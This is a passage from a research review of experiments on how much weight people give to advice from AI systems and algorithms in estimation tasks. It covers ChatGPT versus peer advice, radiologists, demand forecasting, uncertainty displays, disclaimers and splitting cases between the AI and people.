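Most of the loss in score came from students weighting the advice unevenly across questions. If they had applied their own average weight to every question, their score would have improved by 0.085, and raising that weight to its best value would have added only another 0.032. Zhang attributes the unevenness mainly to students who ignored the advice or gave it too much weight, and partly to how they divided their confidence among the other options.

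Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, found a much larger difference between advisers. In a laboratory at Osaka University in 2023 and 2024, 87 students each read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each text a human had written. Ten articles were entirely human-written, ten were generated entirely by a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. After the first estimate, 45 students saw an estimate from GPT-4, which they knew as ChatGPT, and the other 42 saw the first estimate of another student in their group.

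Students gave GPT-4's advice an average weight of 0.59 and their peers' advice 0.33. The two sources were almost equally accurate, missing by an average of 27.9 and 28.1 percentage points, compared with 39.7 for someone who always answered 50%. Since GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than the students, a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible for either source if its errors were not strongly correlated with the students' own. By that standard, the students weighted GPT-4's advice roughly correctly and their peers' advice too little. Their average miss fell from 29.7 points to 26.6 with GPT-4's advice, and from 28.7 to 27.3 with their peers'.

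The comparison is less clean than in the experiments of Logg and colleagues, because the advisers differed in the numbers they gave as well as in name. GPT-4 also answered a slightly different question, since the instructions asked students how much of the text a person wrote, while the prompt asked GPT-4 how real the news was, from 0 (totally fake) to 100 (totally real). A GPT-4 answer of 60 therefore need not mean that a person wrote 60% of the article.

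In 2025, Fu and Hanaki tested 133 more students. Some again saw GPT-4's estimates, while others saw estimates from students in the earlier sessions or from university linguists.

| Adviser | Sessions | Average weight of advice | Average miss of the advice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 27.9 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 0.51 | 27.8 |
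| Students in earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 28.4 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 30.8 |

Students still preferred GPT-4's advice to that of fellow students. But in 2025 they gave the linguists significantly more weight than GPT-4, although the linguists, who had no financial incentive to be accurate, made the largest errors. Fu and Hanaki think that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text changed between the two rounds. But they moved the questions about students' beliefs from after the task to before it, which may also have contributed to the drop from 0.59 to 0.51.

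### Peers, experts and serious decisions

Much of the variation in these results seems to depend on who the human adviser is. People usually favored advice from algorithms and chatbots more when the alternative was other participants, or even an average of thousands of guesses, than when it was an expert. Zhang found no clear difference in the weight people gave to a chatbot and an expert, and neither did the forecasting experiment with enterprise AI, personal AI and a human expert. According to Fu and Hanaki, Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people changed their decisions in medicine and finance more after advice from human experts than from AI. Fu and Hanaki also cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who found no systematic tendency to rely more on AI than on peers in numerical estimation.

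One explanation is that people treat "algorithm" as a sign of quality. In Bailey and colleagues' pooled results, people gave 16 percentage points more weight to advisers described as high-quality than to those described as low-quality, about the same as the largest effect of the algorithm label in Logg and colleagues' experiments. If so, the label should increase the weight people give an AI's advice when the alternative is a random participant, but do little when the alternative is a specialist. It should also stop helping once people have seen the AI's mistakes and can judge its quality without the label.

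People may, however, prefer human advice when a decision is more serious. Filiz and colleagues asked participants to imagine running a business and to choose between an algorithm with a known success rate of 70% and human experts with a known success rate of 60%. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded. The odds and the payment were the same in every version, but the service ranged from weather forecasts and recipes to driving, criminal cases and medical scans. The more serious the possible consequences, the more often people chose the human experts, although this lowered their chance of being paid. Participants did not estimate any numbers in this study.

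The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis on this question. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI and human advice about equally when they only evaluated it. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally. The studies cover consumer decisions such as adopting a health plan, and the summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell from it how far advice would move someone's estimate. But guessing a stranger's weight or the size of a crowd usually matters little to the person guessing, so people may accept a computer's advice more readily on those tasks than when pricing their own house.

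## Can people tell when an AI's estimate deserves more weight?

The way an experimenter describes an adviser changes how much weight people give to all of its estimates. But an AI that is accurate on average can still be far off on particular items. People might recognize those items from facts the AI does not use, their own confidence, the distance between their estimate and the AI's, or the AI's results on earlier items.

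### Facts that the AI does not use

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studies people who predict a quantity with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm uses only "public" features, which the person can also see. The person also has private information, meaning facts that help predict the answer but that the algorithm does not use. This information matters for some predictions and not for others.

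Suppose a shop manager predicts next week's sales of bread, milk and umbrellas. An algorithm uses price, season and past sales to forecast 200 units of each, which is exactly right given those facts. The manager's estimate from the same facts is off by 40 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But the manager also knows that a rival shop will close for the week, which will add 80 units to sales of bread and milk and nothing to sales of umbrellas.

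| Product | Extra sales from the closure | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's own estimate | Actual sales | Best weight on the algorithm | Estimate with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 0 | 200 | 160 | 200 | 1 | 180 |
| Bread | 80 | 200 | 320 | 280 | 0.33 | 260 |
| Milk | 80 | 200 | 240 | 280 | −1 | 220 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues use the term "naive advice weighting" for when people take the same weighted average of their own estimate and the algorithm's every time, whatever they know about the item. A manager who does this by giving the algorithm a weight of 0.5 on every product will rely on it too little for umbrellas, where the manager's private information is worthless, and too much for bread, where that information matters.

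No compromise between the two milk forecasts would have been accurate, because the algorithm's 200 and the manager's 240 were both below actual sales of 280. The manager underestimated ordinary sales, which offset half of the closure's effect in the forecast. The manager would have been right about all three products by adding 80 units to the algorithm's forecast wherever the closure mattered.

A formula shows why a single weight cannot suit both kinds of product. If e is the manager's error on the public facts, v the effect of the private information and w the weight on the algorithm, the final estimate misses by

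(1 − w)·e − w·v

Giving the algorithm more weight removes more of the manager's own error but also discards more of the manager's private information. Suppose the manager's own error is always 40 units, and the private information changes the correct estimate by 80 units for half of the products and by 0 for the rest. Each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best weight on the algorithm is then 0.2 where the private information matters and 1 where it doesn't. A manager who switches between these weights has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 25.3 units. The best single weight is 1/3, which gives a typical error of 32.7 units, or 29% more.

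A manager who always uses 0.6 has the same average weight as the one who switches, but a typical error of 37.5 units.

### Predicting demand for twenty products

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for naive advice weighting in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Private information was valuable for every product in one version of the task, for none in another and for only some in a third. In the first two versions, participants could do well by giving the algorithm the same suitable weight for every product. In the third, they had to notice for which products they should depart from its predictions.

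Participants leaned towards naive advice weighting, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61% in the mixed version. Within one session, they relied too much on the algorithm for some products and too little for others. A warning to trust the algorithm less, or a reminder of how accurate it is, would therefore have helped with some products and hurt with others.

In a second experiment, participants who learned which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, had 25% lower error. A description of the algorithm's training data did not help significantly. A list of features is more useful because the manager can see from it that the forecast already includes the price, so there is no need to adjust for it again, but does not include the rival's closure. By contrast, showing people the model's arithmetic made them worse at correcting its mistakes in some versions of the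 apartment study.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop participants from averaging their own estimates with the algorithm's. They encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's estimate only to account for information the algorithm didn't have. This encouragement reduced error by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that a company feeding human judgement into an algorithm should ask people how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of facts it doesn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. In the paper's mathematical models, this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. A complete forecast from the shop manager would include the 40-unit misjudgement of public facts, while the adjustment would include only the 80 units from the closure.

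People can answer the narrower question only if they know what the algorithm leaves out and roughly how much the missing fact matters. The shop example is easier than most real forecasts because the manager knows the exact figure, 80 units.

### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

Radiologists have private information when they know a patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's reasons for ordering an X-ray, vital signs and lab results. AI developers find this information hard to obtain for practical and privacy reasons. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2023) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combine what they know with an AI's advice.

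The radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the clinical history added, and with both added. The AI was a 2019 image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined assessments of five experienced chest specialists.

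The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did. The history therefore contained useful information that the AI lacked, and the radiologists could use that information when they saw it without the AI's advice.

The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. The advice improved their estimates when the AI's prediction was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved their estimates when they were unsure of their own assessment and made them worse when they were confident. The advice could do harm if, for example, a radiologist who had correctly put the chance of a condition at 5% raised that estimate after seeing an uncertain 40% from the AI.

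Extra information cannot make someone's estimates worse on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have used it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how people revise a probability, and the one that best described the data combines two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on the same X-ray. This second mistake is similar to the correlation neglect in the model of Amin and colleagues.

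People can give an AI's estimate too much weight when they don't realize it relies on the same evidence as their own. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a certain shadow on an X-ray is nine times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the odds by 9, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%. If the AI also reports 50% because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. A radiologist who mistakes the AI's prediction for separate evidence multiplies by 9 again and arrives at 90%.

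In the type of model that Agarwal and colleagues use, someone who gives the AI too little weight multiplies their odds by a smaller number, for example 3 instead of 9. A radiologist who starts at 50%, and should stay there, then moves to 75%. That is 25 points too far, even though the radiologist underweighted the AI.

According to Agarwal and colleagues' theory, AI advice would still help if automation neglect were the only mistake, but less than it could. The advice can become harmful when radiologists ignore the information they share with the AI. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information properly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with the AI's advice.

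### When the AI agrees and when it contradicts

Many AI systems give a verdict instead of a number, such as flagging a payment as fraudulent. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people revise a numerical estimate after such a verdict. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI reaches its verdicts.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate.

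The advice has no numerical value, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice in the usual way and measured movement in percentage points. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants moved 7 points towards the AI's verdict on average, and almost none of their revisions went the other way. But the size of the movement depended on what they had believed beforehand:

- When the verdict confirmed a strong belief, participants hardly moved at all. After "over 21", movement stopped on average once the initial estimate was above about 62%, and after "under 21" once it was below about 31%.
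- When the verdict contradicted a strong belief, they moved the most.
- When their initial estimate was closer to 50%, they moved by a smaller amount.

Bayes' rule implies a different pattern. If a verdict is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, it should move someone from 50% to 75%, from 5% to only about 14%, and from 80% to about 92%. The participants instead treated agreement as uninformative. Someone who had estimated 80% and then heard "over 21" tended to stay near 80%, although a second opinion from a different source should normally make them more certain.

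Kovach and colleagues found that this behaviour fits a model in which people treat the verdict as a condition that their belief should satisfy. If the AI's verdict is "more likely over 21", someone who already thinks so has no reason to change, while someone who puts the chance at 10% moves part of the way to the nearest belief that satisfies the condition. This model predicted participants' average estimates better than the type of model that Agarwal and colleagues used for the radiologists. Each model may be right for its own kind of advice, since the radiologists saw probabilities and these participants saw verdicts.

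The average pattern does not describe everyone, since only 47% of participants individually passed the researchers' test for a point beyond which confirming advice stops influencing them. About half of the participants were told about the AI's training and accuracy, and their revisions followed the same overall pattern as those of participants who were told nothing about it.

### Distance and confidence as cues

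With numerical advice, people can see how far the AI's estimate is from their own. Whether they should use this distance depends on what they know about the errors. If each one's errors are unbiased, follow a bell curve and have the same typical size on every item, and there is no other clue to the answer, then the best weight on the AI's estimate is the same at every distance. A large gap shows that at least one estimate is far off, but not which one.

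The gap between a person's estimate and the AI's helps show which deserves more weight if one of them occasionally makes enormous mistakes. If someone estimates that a jar small enough to fit in one hand holds 300 beans and the AI estimates 50,000, they can safely ignore the advice. But people who know that their own guesses are sometimes wild should move further towards the AI's estimate when the gap is large.

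Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested how doctors respond to an algorithm's advice depending on how far it is from their own estimate. They gave 157 UK general practitioners descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients each. The doctors estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer, then saw the estimate from QCancer, a real risk calculator, and could revise their own.

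The doctors' average weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in research on advice. As in other studies, this average combines different kinds of behaviour. Doctors ignored the advice in 29% of cases, adopted it completely in 27%, and gave it a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12%.

Pálfi and colleagues compared two theories of how people respond to advice that is far from their own estimates. Under the first, people reject distant opinions, so beyond a certain distance they should move their estimates fewer points than they would for moderately distant advice. Under the second, a larger gap is a stronger stimulus, so people move more points as the gap grows, but each additional point of distance has less effect than the one before. Both theories predict that the weight of advice falls with distance, so a falling weight alone does not show that people reject distant advice.

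The doctors' behaviour was closer to the second theory. Their initial estimates were 16.5 points from the calculator's on average, and they moved 10.2 points towards it. They moved about 0.67 points further for each additional point of distance, and this effect weakened only slightly at large distances. The average movement was 62% of the average distance, while the average weight on the advice was 54%, which suggests that the doctors gave somewhat more weight to distant advice than to close advice. Earlier interviews had suggested the opposite, with experienced GPs saying they ignored an algorithm that conflicted with their judgement.

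Doctors also gave a range that they were almost certain contained the right number. The narrower their range, the less they changed their estimate after seeing the calculator's. This is sensible if confident doctors are more accurate, but the analysis did not account for how far each doctor's first estimate was from the calculator's. A doctor who estimates a 2% risk will usually give a narrow range and already be close to the calculator's estimate, which leaves little to change. Some of the apparent effect of confidence may therefore come from low-risk patients.

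The advice also affected the doctors' confidence. Their ranges narrowed on average after they saw the calculator's estimate, and narrowed more when it was close to their own. The doctors apparently did treat agreement as information, but this showed in their ranges, whereas the participants who judged faces could express any gain in certainty only through a single probability.

Confidence that comes from seeing advice can be misleading. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to write plans for events such as a camping trip, which is not an estimation task. In their first experiment, 200 participants could request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. Those who requested it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which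 of 300 participants saw the AI's plan, and seeing it raised participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves.

The researchers had deleted an important step from each of the AI's plans. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the omission. If numerical advice has a similar effect, people may become surer of their own estimates after a series of trials with an AI without becoming more accurate. Their confidence would then lead them to discount advice they still need.

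### Learning how accurate the AI is

People could also judge the AI by its earlier answers, as research shows they can do to some extent with human advisers. Pálfi and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people answered general knowledge questions and received feedback after each. Those with a good adviser gave the advice an average weight of 0.52, and those with a poor one gave it 0.26. Nobody had told them how good their adviser was, so they must have inferred it from the feedback.

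Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how quickly people learn how accurate an AI is. They had 240 participants work on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy on each task was fixed. Participants either accepted the AI's answer or acted independently, so the results concern accept-or-reject decisions. However, the researchers also tracked participants' numerical estimates of the AI's accuracy.

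The researchers compared these beliefs with a standard calculation that treats an initial belief as if it came from earlier trials. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it answer 7 of 10 questions correctly. If it then gets 4 of the next 10 right, the combined record is 11 of 20, and the belief should fall to 55%. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but by roughly half the calculated amount, so the person in the example would still expect 62.5%.

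When people are slow to learn how accurate an AI is, those who start with too high an opinion of it over-rely on it for longer, and those who start with too low an opinion keep ignoring good advice. In an experiment with only ten or twenty items, their beliefs may never come to match the AI's actual accuracy.

Slow learning is compatible with the quick loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues reported, because people could react more strongly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a person's and still react too little to both.

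Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this a failure to start afresh, since the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Some carry-over is reasonable, however, when people know only that the new task uses the same system. The risk is that they hold on to the old belief too long, and their slow learning within tasks suggests that they do.

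Knowing the adviser's general accuracy is not enough either. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) reports a study in which 89 people received answers from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in whether they were better or worse than the participant, how confident their answers sounded, and how well that confidence matched their accuracy.

In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), advice improved participants' performance, but by less than it could have. Participants consistently gave their own judgement too much weight, and the missed improvement was especially large with the best advisers. This held even when participants knew both their own abilities and the adviser's. The researchers think people accept that an adviser is better in general but too often decide that the present case is an exception.

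### Too much weight or too little?

The studies reach different conclusions about whether people give AI advice too much or too little weight, partly because they use different standards for the right weight. Lim and O'Connor's participants gave statistical forecasts and their own estimates roughly equal weight, slightly favouring their own. The weight they gave the forecasts was close to ideal by the usual 50% benchmark, but too low for forecasts that were more accurate than their own estimates.

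The doctors gave the cancer calculator's advice a weight of 0.54, but a much higher weight would probably have been better. The calculator draws on the records of 2.5 million people, and the patient descriptions contained essentially only the facts it uses, so the doctors had no private information that could justify departing from its estimates. The patients were hypothetical, so no outcomes exist to test whether a higher weight would have improved the doctors' estimates. Pálfi and colleagues take the 0.54 as a hopeful sign because earlier studies found that people discounted algorithms heavily. In two of those studies, people gave good algorithms weights of only 0.28 and 0.25, even though the researchers had told them that the advice was good.

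Telling half of the doctors how the calculator worked and how accurate it was made no significant difference to how much they changed their estimates. Describing the training data also had no significant effect in the product experiments. Both descriptions covered the algorithm's overall quality and gave people no way to tell which of its estimates deserved more weight.

The radiologists, the participants in the Milan study and the Berkeley students who saw a chatbot's answers all gave advice too little weight, even after accounting for its accuracy. The study using photographs of faces can't show whether people weighted advice correctly, because its participants knew nothing about how the AI produced its verdicts, so there was no single correct way to revise their answers. In the product experiments, the same people gave advice too little weight in some cases and too much in others.

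It is therefore safer to conclude that people vary the weight they give AI advice too little, or for the wrong reasons, than that they generally trust AI too much or too little. The researchers in Milan describe the excuse that the adviser is usually right but not this time. That excuse is reasonable for a shop manager who has just heard that the rival shop will be closed, but not for someone who has only a feeling to go on.

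## Which changes to the procedure improve the final estimate?

People vary the weight they give an AI's estimate too little, or for the wrong reasons, so researchers have tried changing the procedure. Some changes alter the advice, for instance by adding a warning, but let the participant make the final estimate. Others let a rule or a second person decide how much weight to give the AI's answer. Altering the advice has improved accuracy little in the estimation tasks where researchers have measured it. Using a rule or a second person has improved accuracy more, but mostly in tasks with only two possible answers.

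### Warnings, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to a chatbot's advice. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and kept 397 after attention checks. Participants estimated the contents of two real jars from photographs. One jar held 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. For each jar, participants gave an initial estimate, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave a final estimate. They also answered two multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test.

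The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of advice:

- Plain advice gave a recommended number and an explanation of how to arrive at it.
- Advice with a disclaimer added a sentence reminding people to verify the information.
- Highlighted advice had red or pink shading on words that the model had been unsure of when it wrote them. The darker shade marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and the lighter one those below about 61%.
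- Advice with a withheld answer left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to work out the recommended number themselves.

Bo and colleagues set the recommended numbers at five levels (very low, low, good, high and very high compared with the true count) and drew one at random for each participant and jar, so the advice did not reflect GPT-4o's real accuracy. They chose the levels so that good and bad advice would be about equally common, to see how people respond to both. The experiment therefore shows how well people tell good advice from bad, not what they would achieve with GPT-4o's own estimates.

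Initial estimates missed the true count by 45.7% on average and final estimates by 47.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the three changes made final estimates significantly more accurate than plain advice did.

The advice reduced the average underestimation from 20.2% to 5.6%. An average can improve without individual estimates getting any closer to the true value. For example, two people might both guess 360 for a jar of 450 beans, and then one copies advice of 250 while the other copies advice of 650. Their average is now exactly right, but each person is off by 200 beans instead of 90.

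Bo and colleagues also calculated that if everyone had submitted whichever was closer to the truth, their initial estimate or the AI's, the average error would have been 29.0%. No participant could do this reliably without knowing the count, but the gap between 47.0% and 29.0% gives an idea of how much accuracy people lost by following bad advice and ignoring good advice.

### How many people relied on the advice

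To measure reliance, the researchers left out the 11% of trials in which the initial estimate was already within 10% of the advice, or within a slightly wider margin for small numbers. They counted an answer as reliant if its weight of advice was above a cut-off, and tried three cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.01, which counts almost any move towards the advice, 79.7% of answers were reliant. The share was 60.7% with a cut-off of 0.5, and 32.7% with 0.99, which requires moving nearly all the way to the advice. About a third of answers therefore copied the advice or went past it, a fifth ignored it or moved away from it, and the remaining 47% were compromises.

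The next table compares the four kinds of advice. Advice counts as helpful if following it improved the participant's estimate or would have improved it. The first two columns of figures count any move towards the advice as following it. The other columns give the rate at which people followed helpful advice divided by the rate at which they followed harmful advice, so a value of 1 means they could not tell the two apart.

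| Advice | Followed helpful advice | Resisted harmful advice | Ratio, cut-off 0.01 | Ratio, cut-off 0.5 | Ratio, cut-off 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91% | 15% | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| Disclaimer | 91% | 22% | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| Highlighted words | 93% | 23% | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Withheld answer | 67% | 43% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

None of the nine ratios for altered advice differed significantly from the ratio for plain advice at the same cut-off, so none of the changes significantly improved appropriate reliance on this task.

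Withholding the answer had the largest effect. People resisted much more of the harmful advice, but they also ignored much more of the helpful advice, probably because some did not think the arithmetic was worth the trouble. Relative to the time they had spent on their initial estimate, participants also spent nearly twice as long on this advice as others did on plain advice.

The disclaimer lowered the average weight of advice. With the strictest cut-off, people who saw it resisted harmful advice in 79% of cases, compared with 68% for plain advice. They also copied helpful advice less often (39% of cases compared with 47%), although that difference could be due to chance.

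Highlighting may have failed because it showed how predictable each word was to the model, which need not be related to how far the recommended number is from the truth. A language model can assign high probability to every word in a calculation that starts from a bad guess about the width of the jar. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice did.

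On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple warning can help, but it is one significant result among twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

Some features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. Everyone made an initial estimate, which can prompt people to think more carefully, so the three changes were added to a procedure that already encouraged some care. Participants also earned a bonus for any estimate within 10% of the true count, whether initial or final. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this gave unsure participants a reason to submit two different answers, since they then had two chances at the bonus. Participants also saw only two jars, so they could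 not learn much about how often the AI was wrong.

### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Showing an AI's uncertainty can only help if the AI is less accurate when its stated uncertainty is higher. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) built this relationship into an experiment on house prices in *Balancing the Unknown*. Participants estimated a house's price from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. They then saw a simulated AI's estimate as a range and could revise their own. For example, an uncertainty of 3% on a $100,000 house gave a range from $97,000 to $103,000.

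Holstein and colleagues studied whether the cause of an AI's uncertainty matters. An AI may be unsure because prices vary for reasons its data do not capture, such as a buyer's taste. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which participants knew as "data uncertainty". The AI may also be unsure because it has seen too few similar houses, which is epistemic or "knowledge" uncertainty. More examples would reduce knowledge uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

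In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses, and the range came with one of the two labels. The researchers calculated the weight of advice from the middle of the range. People gave wide ranges less weight than narrow ones, and the label made no significant difference. As ranges widened, weights seemed to fall somewhat faster with the label about the AI's lack of knowledge, but this may have been chance.

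A second experiment, in which 80 new participants each assessed 16 homes, compared the range alone with a version that also graded each kind of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high". The average weight was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the grades, again not a significant difference. Among people who saw the grades, the weight averaged 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The median when both were very high was 0, so at least half of those answers did not move towards the AI's estimate.

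All participants had passed a comprehension check, so they probably understood the distinction but didn't act on it. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small effect.

Giving uncertain advice less weight was the right response, at least in the first experiment. The researchers moved the middle of each range away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, in a random direction, so the middle of a range with 40% uncertainty was off by about 30%. For a hypothetical participant whose own estimates typically miss by 40%, the best weight on the middle of the range would be 0.97 at an uncertainty of 10%, 0.53 at 50% and 0.26 at 90%.

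Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether the final estimates became more accurate. When a participant's initial estimate already lay inside the AI's range, the weight on the AI's advice dropped to roughly 0.3, however wide the range was. Participants apparently took the range as confirmation of their own estimate. This is a problem because a less certain AI gives wider ranges, which will seem to confirm more initial estimates. A range of ±90% around $200,000, for example, runs from $20,000 to $380,000 and would include almost any guess.

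### Asking only for an adjustment

People who know which features an algorithm uses make better use of its estimates, but they still have to combine those estimates with their own in their heads. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose removing that step by asking people only how much to adjust the forecast for facts the algorithm does not use.

In the earlier shop example, the manager misjudges the facts that the algorithm also has by 40 units, and private information changes sales by 80 units for half of the products. Suppose that the manager also misjudges the effect of the private information, typically by 20 units on every product, and that the two errors are independent. If the manager gives a complete forecast, it contains both errors, and combining it with the algorithm's forecast using the best single weight leaves a typical error of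 35.1 units. If the manager reports only the adjustment for private information, the final forecast avoids the 40-unit error and the typical error is 20 units.

In this example, asking for adjustments is no longer better when the manager's adjustments are off by 40 units, as much as the manager's reading of the public facts. That could happen if people adjust out of habit. If a form has an empty box for every product, a manager may feel tempted to fill in each one, even for products where the algorithm has missed nothing.

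The method also depends on the algorithm using its inputs correctly. In the apartment study, the models overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and participants could see both room counts. A request for missing information does not cover this error, because the models already had both counts. A company would need a separate way for staff to report that the algorithm has used a fact badly.

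Ibrahim, Kim and Tong also tested the adjustment question in controlled experiments with students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the results supported their mathematical models. In the product-demand study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only to account for information it lacked also helped, although they still chose the final number.

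### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Another option is to split the cases between the AI and people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. Participants read statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true, and used a slider to rate how likely each was to be true. They could look things up, and reported doing so for almost two thirds of the statements. The researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, counting anything above 50% as "true", so this is a true-or-false task even though people answered with probabilities.

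The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers had adjusted its probabilities against known answers so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. Participants saw the adjusted probability without first making their own estimate.

In a first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying it. A person who correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's could never do worse than the AI, because they could always accept its answer.

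Agarwal and colleagues then tested five procedures with new participants.

| Procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| People decide and see only which of three levels the probability falls in | 72.5% |
| AI alone, for comparison | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
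| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| Fitted rule that combines people's answers with the AI's, for comparison | 75.3% |

People who got AI advice on every statement did better than people alone, but not better than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and people the rest, beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI was so unsure of those cases that its probability gave people little information.

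The fitted rule in the last row combined the AI's probability with the answer people gave after seeing it, for every statement. It was hardly better than leaving the confident cases to the AI, so a more elaborate way of combining the two offered almost no gain in this task.

Participants did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers' fitted model estimates that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how people used the AI's probability would have added only 0.1. The radiologists instead gave the AI's information too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

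In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also make predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, with access to the web. The model alone was right about 86.4% of statements. People who saw its probability for every statement would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 points less than the model. Splitting the cases between people and the AI would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. Nobody has tested these predictions with real participants. They assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

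The same division of labour could work for estimates if the AI's stated uncertainty is reliable. Suppose an AI typically misses by 10 beans on half of the jars and by 50 on the other half, and its stated uncertainty correctly identifies which are which. A person typically misses by 40 on every jar, with errors independent of the AI's, and always moves 40% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's.

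| Procedure | Typical error, confident jars | Typical error, uncertain jars | Typical error, all jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI alone | 10 | 50 | 36.1 |
| Person with advice on every jar | 24.3 | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| AI on confident jars, person with advice on the rest | 10 | 31.2 | 23.2 |
| Best possible weight on each jar | 9.7 | 31.2 | 23.1 |

As in the fact-checking experiment, splitting the jars does almost as well as the ideal rule, and the person looks at only half of them. The benefit depends on the AI being less confident when its estimates are worse. If it were confident about jars it badly misjudged, the person would not correct the estimates that most needed it.

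### A second person instead of advice

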